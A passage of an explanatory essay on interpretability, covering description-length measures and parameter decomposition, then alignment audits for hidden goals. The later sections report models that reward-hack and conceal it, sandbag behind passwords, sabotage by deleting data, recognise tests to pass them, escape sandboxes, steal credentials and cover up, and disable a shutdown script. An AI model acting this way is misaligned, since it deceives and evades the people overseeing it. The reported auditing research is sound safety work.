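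Even the 2,006-bit figure is based on a dictionary that covers passages nobody will ever write. For a real collection of a billion tokens, a billion entries are enough, so naming one takes 30 bits and the whole message shrinks to 37. But the receiver also needs the dictionary, and each entry contains 768 numbers. The formula omits the dictionary because a fixed dictionary adds a negligible number of bits per token when there is enough data. If the dictionary grows with the data, the added bits per token never become negligible, and counting the dictionary here adds about 5,376 bits per token.

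The sparsest set of features doesn't always give the shortest description. Suppose that two properties, A and B, are each present on 10 per cent of tokens. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each property, or it can learn three features, for A alone, B alone, and both together. Three features are always sparser, since a token with both properties activates one feature instead of two. If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1 per cent of tokens. Coding each feature separately then takes 0.94 bits per token with two features and 0.95 with three, so two features give a slightly shorter description. If A and B coincide on 8 per cent of tokens, two features still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.69, so adding a feature for the combination shortens the description.

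Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that rebuilt the pictures equally well. Autoencoders with small dictionaries had features that were fragments of digits, and those with very large dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits from the training set. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features resembled pen strokes that appear in several digits.

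They also require that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations. A short code doesn't guarantee this, since it can be short precisely because each symbol's meaning depends on the others.

### From activations to weights

A sparse autoencoder leaves the weights unexplained, and a transcoder replaces some of them with a different kind of network, which may compute the same outputs in a different way. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) proposed splitting up the original weights instead. Jake Mendel, who raised the ZIP objection, is a co-author.

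They assume that a network doesn't use everything it has learned on every input. If some part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part should not change the output when the text is about something else. The aim is to find parts that make the description of each input short.

The simplest part of a weight matrix is a *rank-one* matrix, which has the form uvᵀ for two lists of numbers u and v. Applied to activations x, it gives

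(uvᵀ)x = u(v · x)

so it measures how strongly x matches the pattern v and writes out the pattern u in proportion. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size takes only 3,840 numbers to specify. More complicated components are sums of several such matrices, and their rank is roughly the number of matrices in the sum.

Braun and colleagues derived their training objective from a count of bits. With C components in total, the cost of describing one input is

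Σ (log₂ C + α × rank)

where the sum runs over the components that the input uses and α is the number of bits charged for each unit of rank. Suppose C is 10,000, so that naming a component takes 13.3 bits, and let α be 10. Two rank-one components that are each used on 1,000 tokens cost 46,600 bits if they stay separate. Merged, they cost 33.3 bits on every token that uses either, which comes to 33,300 bits if they always occur together and 66,600 if they never do. Merging pays once they share about 600 tokens.

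Whoever wants the explanation has to choose α, just as they have to choose λ in Queloz and Beckmann's formula, because the network doesn't determine it. If α is zero, all the components merge and the decomposition is just the original network. If α is very large, every component stays at rank one.

This first method found the known mechanisms in toy networks but was impractical for anything larger. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess how many components the network would use on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the memory needed by using rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. They also trained small helper networks to predict which subcomponents the network uses on a given input, and checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. They too tested their method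 only on toy networks.

### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a language model. They want components that meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the network's weights.
2. Each input needs only a few of them.
3. Anyone can remove the ones an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
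4. Each is as simple as possible.

A helper network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. During training, the researchers multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. If its importance is 0, then m equals r and the piece may be fully present, absent or anything between. Training rewards low importances, but also demands that the output stay the same whatever values r takes.

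The words "in any combination" matter when parts cancel or replace each other. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network, cutting one of neuron 0's connections did harm only if its other connections were left in place. A method that only removed all the supposedly unneeded parts together could therefore wrongly classify that connection as unneeded. The simulated bacterium has the opposite problem, since each gene in its two groups of transport genes looks unneeded when removed alone. Testing every combination would reveal both mistakes.

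A rank-one piece isn't necessarily simple. If two unrelated mechanisms respond to patterns v₁ and v₂ but write out the same pattern u, then uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is important. For a piece important on n tokens, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). One piece used on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 units to the penalty, while two pieces used on 500 tokens each add about 8,970 in total. Alone, this penalty would encourage endless splitting, as sparsity does in an autoencoder, so the removal requirement has to stop it.

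### What the pieces of a small language model do

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on a large public collection of text. They split its 24 main weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, into rank-one pieces. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. On average, 205 of these were important for any one token.

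Naming 205 pieces out of 9,972 takes about 2,700 bits, and those 205 pieces contain between 1 and 3 per cent as many numbers as the original matrices. The description of a single token is therefore short, but the complete set of 9,972 pieces contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many of the pieces come from the larger matrices.

The helper network that decides which pieces matter is larger still. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. One could leave its size out of the description's length by treating it as a search tool and then testing its suggestions by removing pieces. Gross and colleagues similarly leave the effort of finding an explanation out of the length of a proof. But anyone who wants to explain how the model handles a new input needs either the helper network or another search.

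With all the pieces present, the model predicts text almost as well as the original, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raises the loss to 2.94, which adds about a third of a bit per token. The original model predicted this well after only 12 per cent of its training, so the 205 pieces miss much of what it learned afterwards.

Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. One responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to words for positions in time. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested how recognisable the roles are by giving a language model several passages on which a piece was important and one on which it was not, then asking it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as features from conventionally trained transcoders.

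This method also splits up attention, whereas the graphs of Haiku keep attention weights fixed. Two pieces together direct attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others in the same matrix changed little. Both are important on nearly every token. If a layer had many circuits in constant use like this one, the method would have trouble separating them, as a reply in the discussion of *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the announcement of the work, concedes.

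When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, their pieces preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. However, they had trained the pieces to preserve the final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained both for the same objective, the pieces no longer did better, though they did hold up better when the test differed from the training objective.

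The decomposition also has a clearer advantage over transcoders in how it uses extra capacity. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with between half and four times the original number of available pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by the count used in that experiment. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

### A component for every input

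Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show why unneeded components should be removable in every combination. For any network and any set of training inputs, one can make up a simple component θₓ for each input x that gives the network's output on x, and declare that x needs only this component. One can then add a leftover component, equal to the network's weights minus all the made-up ones, and declare that no input needs it.

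For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs 3x₁ + 5x₂ and has three training inputs.

| Component | Its weights | The input said to need it | Its output on that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0) | (1, 1) | 8 |
| B | (0, 11) | (2, 1) | 11 |
| C | (13, 0) | (1, 2) | 13 |
| Leftover | (−18, −6) | none | – |

All three outputs are correct, and the components add up to (3, 5), as they should. Each input uses one component, and no component could be much simpler. Even with a billion inputs in the data set, 30 bits would be enough to specify which component to use. Yet the list is only a look-up table of the training data. It fails on the new input (3, 1), where the network gives 14 but the components A, B and C give 24, 11 and 39.

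Only A is supposed to matter on the input (1, 1), so under the removal requirement, removing any combination of B, C and the leftover should leave the output at 8. These three contribute 11, 13 and −24, which sum to zero, so the output is 8 whether all three are kept or all three are removed. The other six combinations give 19, 21, −16, 32, −5 and −3. A researcher who compared only the full network with component A would have accepted the table, but testing any other combination would have shown that it fails the requirement.

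A faithful split of this network is (3, 0) and (0, 5). It gives a longer description of every training input, because each one requires both components. But on the input (1, 0) the second component contributes zero, so removing it there doesn't change the output, and the same two components cover every possible input.

The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still give the right output for both inputs. The made-up components fail this test, since A and B together give 19 on (1, 1).

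Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary would rule out this look-up table too, because a billion made-up components take far more bits than the network's own weights. A billion dictionary entries cancelled the savings in GPT-2's activations in the same way. But this count wouldn't rule out every spurious split. In an earlier version of the counterexample, from Braun and colleagues, the components are separate expert networks, one for each task the original can do, again with a leftover. The number of components then depends on the number of tasks, which could be small, and the experts could still work quite differently from the original.

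### Searching for harmful removals

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, and random removals may miss harmful combinations that are rare. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an *adversarial* search, which repeatedly adjusts the removals to damage the output as much as possible, and trained the pieces to withstand it. When they trained the pieces without this search, a later search could find removals that made the output worse than random.

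The adversarial search also changes the circuits found. Given a prompt containing an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", the model predicts the closing bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues found a graph of 14 pieces that made this prediction, but it failed completely when they used the search to choose which of the other pieces to remove. For a shorter version of the prompt, the graph they found with the adversarial search had 162 pieces. They suspect that small subnetworks found by earlier methods would fail in the same way, and *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also says that the result casts some doubt on such subnetworks.

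Their own decomposition only partly passes the test. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match, to measure how far the output moved from the original model's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would score at most about 11. A long enough search can therefore make the output much worse than that of such a model by removing only pieces that the original model supposedly doesn't need.

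Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to the removal of unused circuits would be too strict. Suppose an input leaves 100 circuits unused, but each still adds a little noise, +0.01 for half of them and −0.01 for the other half. The noise adds up to zero, and removing circuits at random usually leaves less than 0.1. But removing only the 50 negative ones leaves 0.5, which may change the answer. Gross and colleagues had the same trouble with worst cases in their proofs.

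Bushnaq and colleagues kept the search from exploiting such accidents by making it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts in the evaluation. The figure of 40.2 is therefore harder to attribute to accidents, because the same removals had to do damage across 128 passages. They think the method can be made much more resistant to such removals, but admit that its present resistance may be too low for combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

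For now, they suggest a practical standard: a decomposition should remain valid under the removals people are likely to make. This is sensible for someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and can check the result, but it doesn't show which untested removals are safe. They were more confident in their announcement than in the paper, calling the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", according to the narrated version on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

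### Changing the emoticons

The pieces also allow direct edits, since each one reads one pattern and writes another. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted the model to end every emoticon with "o", making a surprised face. Most colons don't begin an emoticon, so they couldn't simply change what follows every colon. In the third layer they found six pieces that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon. They chose one and replaced the pattern it writes with the one that makes "o" more likely.

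The first editing technique the researchers tried worked. They had predicted from the map which piece to change, what to change it to and roughly where the effect would appear, which is better evidence than getting a desired result by trial and error. But they did not predict the size of the side effects, and they had picked the task because its pieces looked unusually specialised.

For comparison, they retrained the same weight matrix with LoRA, a standard method that adds a small trained correction. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects on both, so retraining achieved the goal more cleanly without anyone needing to understand the matrix.

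That comparison helped LoRA somewhat, though, because the researchers found its training examples by looking for tokens on which their chosen piece was important. They also measured success on those tokens, so any emoticons that the piece misses did not count against either method.

A hackathon project, *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, similarly trained selected pieces of the same model. Performance improved at once when training switched to the one piece whose label mentioned only German. In this single exploratory case, the label helped in choosing what to change.

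### Which description should be short?

Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a network's activations, and parameter decomposition shortens the description of the weights it uses on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues would rather have a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output. Counting the weights in use is only a proxy for this, and they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

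In the "pizza" network for modular addition, for example, a few rank-one pieces might describe the weights of the MLP layer, but you couldn't find the integral that Yip and colleagues found by reading the numbers in them. The integral describes the computation in one line, although it gives little information about any individual weight.

The circuit graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues drew don't describe the computation either. A graph shows how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt, but calculating the model's answer also requires knowing how the pieces combine inside each neuron, where the response is not a simple sum. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study this.

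Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that covers the parts and the way they fit together. They define *compositional description length* as

bits for the wiring + bits for the parts + bits for interpreting the parts

The wiring and the parts make up the *representation cost*, which depends only on how someone divides the model. The *interpretation cost* is the difficulty of connecting the parts' functions to concepts the reader already has.

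The adder in the 6502 microprocessor shows how the length of a description depends on the representation. It takes about 1.2 million bits to describe as one table, but as a chain of one-bit adders it takes only one 16-bit table, used eight times, and roughly 110 bits to describe the wiring. The reader also has to learn, once, what a one-bit adder does.

In the usual MDL sum, a model can save bits by leaving some of the data unexplained. Gauderis and colleagues instead limit the error and look for the shortest description within that limit. They can do this because the network is known exactly, with no measurement noise. The limit applies to every part, so each part's description must be enough to reconstruct what the part does. Calling a part "a mathematical function" would be true and very short, but it would fail because it doesn't specify which function.

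Their measure also adds length for every different part, so a look-up table with a billion components would have an extremely long description. This goes some way towards the "compositional compression" that a commenter asked for in the ZIP discussion, though the commenter didn't say how to measure it. But the measure doesn't automatically include a test of removals. Gauderis and colleagues say that researchers who want the explanation to hold under interventions should measure the error on interventions too.

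Splitting a model into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues prove that this condition always holds when the code for the parts gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. The proof is correct, but using it requires knowing which models are easier to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues consider this partly subjective because it depends on what the reader knows and wants.

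In the 67-million-parameter model, the pieces contain 15 to 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they came from, and the wiring between them would add more. Unless the pieces can be stored at much lower precision, the split probably saves few bits and may require more. It would then count as an improvement only because people find the pieces easier to understand than the original matrices, and nobody has measured that advantage in bits.

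## Audits for hidden goals: when a model is understood well enough to trust

A map of a model can also be tested by whether it helps investigators find an unknown fault. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a fault into a language model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. As with Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, the result can be checked because the right answer is known, in this case by the first team.

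### A hidden goal and four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the auditing game that most later ones follow. They gave a model a hidden goal of *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. Some of the teams used interpretability tools productively, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which took part in the experiment.

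Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played it many times, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its activations. The agent found the goal in 13 per cent of its attempts. When a second program pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent confirmed this prediction when it asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland and the model told it to pack bottled water.

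These rates may be too high, because the researchers also used this game while developing the agent. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that a small fraction of the documents in the investigators' data set were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. If a model developed a hidden goal by accident, its training data might contain no description of that goal.

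### Fifty-six models and fourteen faults

Testing on one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56, covering every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. The behaviours include flattering the user, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that cheats on tests when a problem is impossible. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. This criterion is generous, because someone would still have to find out which guess was right.

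| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

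The three best tools make the model produce text in an unusual format, where its training to conceal the behaviour may not apply. None of them looks inside the model. They helped only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them, and did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

On the easiest models, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but when the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. In that case, the features pointed the agent towards questions about AI policy. With two of the tools that work from outside the model, however, the agent found the same behaviour in 15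 of 16 runs.

The comparison partly reflects how the researchers packaged the tools. The sparse autoencoder processed activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the best outside tools generated new prompts and could use hints from the agent. A behaviour that appears only when someone mentions a particular law may leave little trace in the activations from general prompts. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

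Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found the same ranking with simpler secrets. One model, for example, acted on its knowledge of the user's gender but denied having it. Making a model continue from the words "My secret is" worked very well, and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less.

This ranking might not hold for commercial models. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 essay by Neel Nanda, notes that companies put far more effort into making their models appear friendly than researchers put into these test models. If so, a commercial model's outputs may reveal less than a test model's, and its activations may be relatively more useful. Nobody has tested this directly, because there is no list of a commercial model's hidden faults to check the results against.

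Interpretability did better in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). The researchers planted odd objectives in two models, such as promoting an invented brand of mousse. They then trained a new sparse autoencoder on the part of the activations that an atlas of features from other models could not account for. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. However, they ranked the features by comparing text in which the objective appeared with text in which it didn't. An auditor who doesn't yet know the objective would first have to find prompts that bring it out.

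All these faults come from narrow extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that help with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what automated auditors bring out can depend on the context they receive, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Recognising a model with nothing wrong

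In the games so far, every model had a fault. An auditor examining a model before its release doesn't know whether it has a fault, and must also avoid condemning a sound model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute to study *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could. The game also included models that did not sandbag. The red team trained two of the five models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. It could also give any model harmless oddities, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

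After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three sound models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Labeling every model sound would have classified three correctly. The team's probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, detected deception in one sandbagger, but they also responded to the harmless oddities.

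In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example from the test fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, and the blue team's final score was two out of five. Sandbagging was therefore easier to remove than to detect. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers for now, but warn that a password-locked model may be easier to fix than one that underperforms for its own reasons. They also had only one blue team, and another might have done better or worse.

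Anthropic has tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and included two models that were not saboteurs. Petri, an automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who normally works on these audits then read the reports and the most suspicious conversations, and within two hours correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs.

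Without him, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but the summaries and averages obscured it. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 for misconduct on a ten-point scale and the rest average 3, those 20 raise the overall average by less than 0.06.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They had not trained the sabotaging models to hide. The auditing game also relied on the models' behaviour, so it is evidence for reading transcripts carefully, not for mapping a model's internals.

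### Internal evidence in release decisions

When AI companies release a new model, they publish a *system card* describing how they tested it. Google DeepMind's essay recounts the best-known use of evidence from inside a model in such testing, which involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

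Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented awareness of being tested. They subtracted this direction from the activations while the model took the tests, a technique called *steering*, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers did not claim to understand the model's goals, but they had found a specific fault. It was mainly in the tests, which could no longer show how the model would behave when it didn't suspect it was being tested.

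Even the narrower claim could be wrong if the subtracted direction also contained something related to misconduct, because the steering might then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here but thinks researchers should test for it.

Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Overview*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that earlier versions escaped sandboxes, stole credentials and deliberately covered up what they had done, and that the final version did these things far less often. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, describes a sparse autoencoder with features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Features like these were active during some of the episodes. This is evidence that the model represented what it was doing as concealment, which a transcript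 may leave unclear, but it is little help in judging episodes that nobody found.

The overall judgment rests on more than evidence about the model's internals. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The safeguards it lists are safer training environments, alignment assessments, monitoring inside the company and security controls. Several of these would be useful even if nobody understood the model.

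Amodei hopes for more, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expects such tests to become a key part of how companies decide whether to release their most capable models. In April 2025, Anthropic set a target for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027, which would still leave some undetected.

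### How much understanding to aim for

Kästner and Crook think this is too modest. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that safety requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, and that explaining its parts separately isn't enough.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes a practical case for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A programmer with a faulty program can print a few values and guess what is wrong. If she opens a debugger, she may see at once that several of her assumptions were false, including some she didn't know she had made. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. This is close to Queloz and Beckmann's view that we value understanding because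 it indicates who will cope with unfamiliar conditions.

Gao's evidence of progress comes from small models. A circuit published in 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than 1,500 channels, spread across over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new models to be easy to read, and has not yet done the same for an existing model. Gao also admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far.

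One commenter replies that the goal may be impossible even in principle. To answer even one question about a model perfectly, a person has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model would change the answer, so she needs the details of the whole model. She could settle for a well-supported estimate, but the commenter sees little difference between that and the less ambitious approach. The argument seems right about perfect answers but is less convincing about estimates, since a more complete map of the model could still make them much better.

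Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse engineering in 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, but could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. The researchers now choose a task with a checkable result and try the simplest methods first.

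One such task was to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it, one to finish a set of mathematics problems and one to allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. They explained the behaviour well enough to change it without examining the model's activations. The explanation may not apply to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

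*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that this approach rewards whatever beats the simpler methods on a task, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda's team accepts part of the objection. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but fail to detect real deception. The team responds by repeatedly asking how the task might differ from the real goal, which works only for differences that someone thinks of. Researchers judged by how much they understand can also fool themselves, and the team believes it did so in 2024.

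A third group doubts that a short account of a large model exists. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind must fit in about a kilobyte, so the description would have to shrink a billionfold. They suspect that if this were possible, engineers could have built a much smaller model to begin with. They also argue that a summary loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

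The first argument applies to an account of the whole model. It doesn't rule out a short account of one behaviour, just as the complexity of the rat cell's signalling didn't prevent Transtrum and Qiu from describing one response with a single number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that neural networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an auditor is usually looking for them.

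Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study and alter patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Steering Sonnet 4.5 was an experiment of this kind, so the sceptics and the pragmatists would often do the same work. *The limited upside of interpretability* goes further and argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the same environment. But an auditor can't run a model in situations she hasn't thought of, and a model may behave differently in a copy of a situation than in the real one, as Sonnet 4.5 showed.

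### Finding a fault and ruling one out

An auditor can sometimes find a fault without fully understanding the model. If the agent's tools show that a model brings up bottled water obsessively, they don't also need to show how it does arithmetic. The auditor can also check the finding without the tools, by asking the model for travel advice and seeing whether it mentions bottled water. To rule out a fault, however, the auditor needs a limit on what the unexplained parts of the model can do.

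The evidence a clean audit provides therefore depends on how often the audit misses a fault. Suppose 100 models out of 1,000 have a hidden fault, and an audit never flags a sound model. If the audit finds 58 per cent of the faults, as the best tool in AuditBench did, 942 models pass and 42 of them are faulty. That is about 4.5 per cent, down from 10 per cent before the audit. The average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, about 8 per cent of the models that pass would still be faulty. For only one in a thousand passing models to be faulty, the audit would have to catch more than 99 per cent of the faults.

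In a 2025 essay, Nanda asks how much of a model one would have to understand, whether 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent, to be sure that it contains no deception. If an explanation correctly predicts harmless behaviour on 99 per cent of requests, and the model receives a million requests a day, the explanation fails on 10,000 of them. If the model deliberately inserts a security flaw into someone's code ten times a day, all ten cases could be among those 10,000, and the explanation would still be 99 per cent correct. By itself, the explanation guarantees only that the model misbehaves at most 10,000 times a day.

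Testing the model on 300 random requests would give a similar limit with much less work. A model that misbehaved on 1 per cent of requests would have only about a 5 per cent chance of behaving well on all 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This test fails if the model recognises it, but the 99 per cent figure may have the same weakness, because researchers usually measure how much an explanation covers by trying it on test inputs.

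Accounting for 99 per cent of what a model's weights contain would not be enough either, because the missing 1 per cent could include most of a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour to a model with 70 billion weights by adding a correction of rank 64 to its weight matrices. Even a correction to every matrix in every layer would take only about 830 million numbers to specify, or 1.2 per cent of the size of the model.

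A proved worst-case bound like the one Gross and colleagues calculated would cover the omitted part, but nobody has a useful one for a large model. Nanda doubts that any method will be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, and recommends combining methods that fail for different reasons. Two methods that miss 20 and 30 per cent of faults would together miss only 6 per cent if their failures were unrelated, but still 20 per cent if the second missed every fault that the first did. A model that has learned to conceal something may well defeat several methods at once.

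A commenter on Nanda's essay suggests that researchers who understand 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contains. They would then not have to put a limit on what the discarded part might do. Another commenter replies that, as far as he knows, no explanation so far accounts for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addresses. Nanda adds that parts that make sense separately may still do something unexpected together.

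The simplified model would also be less capable. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces their small language model supposedly needed, it predicted text noticeably worse. A company that ran only the parts of a model it understood would have to accept a similar loss, while its competitors might keep using their full models.
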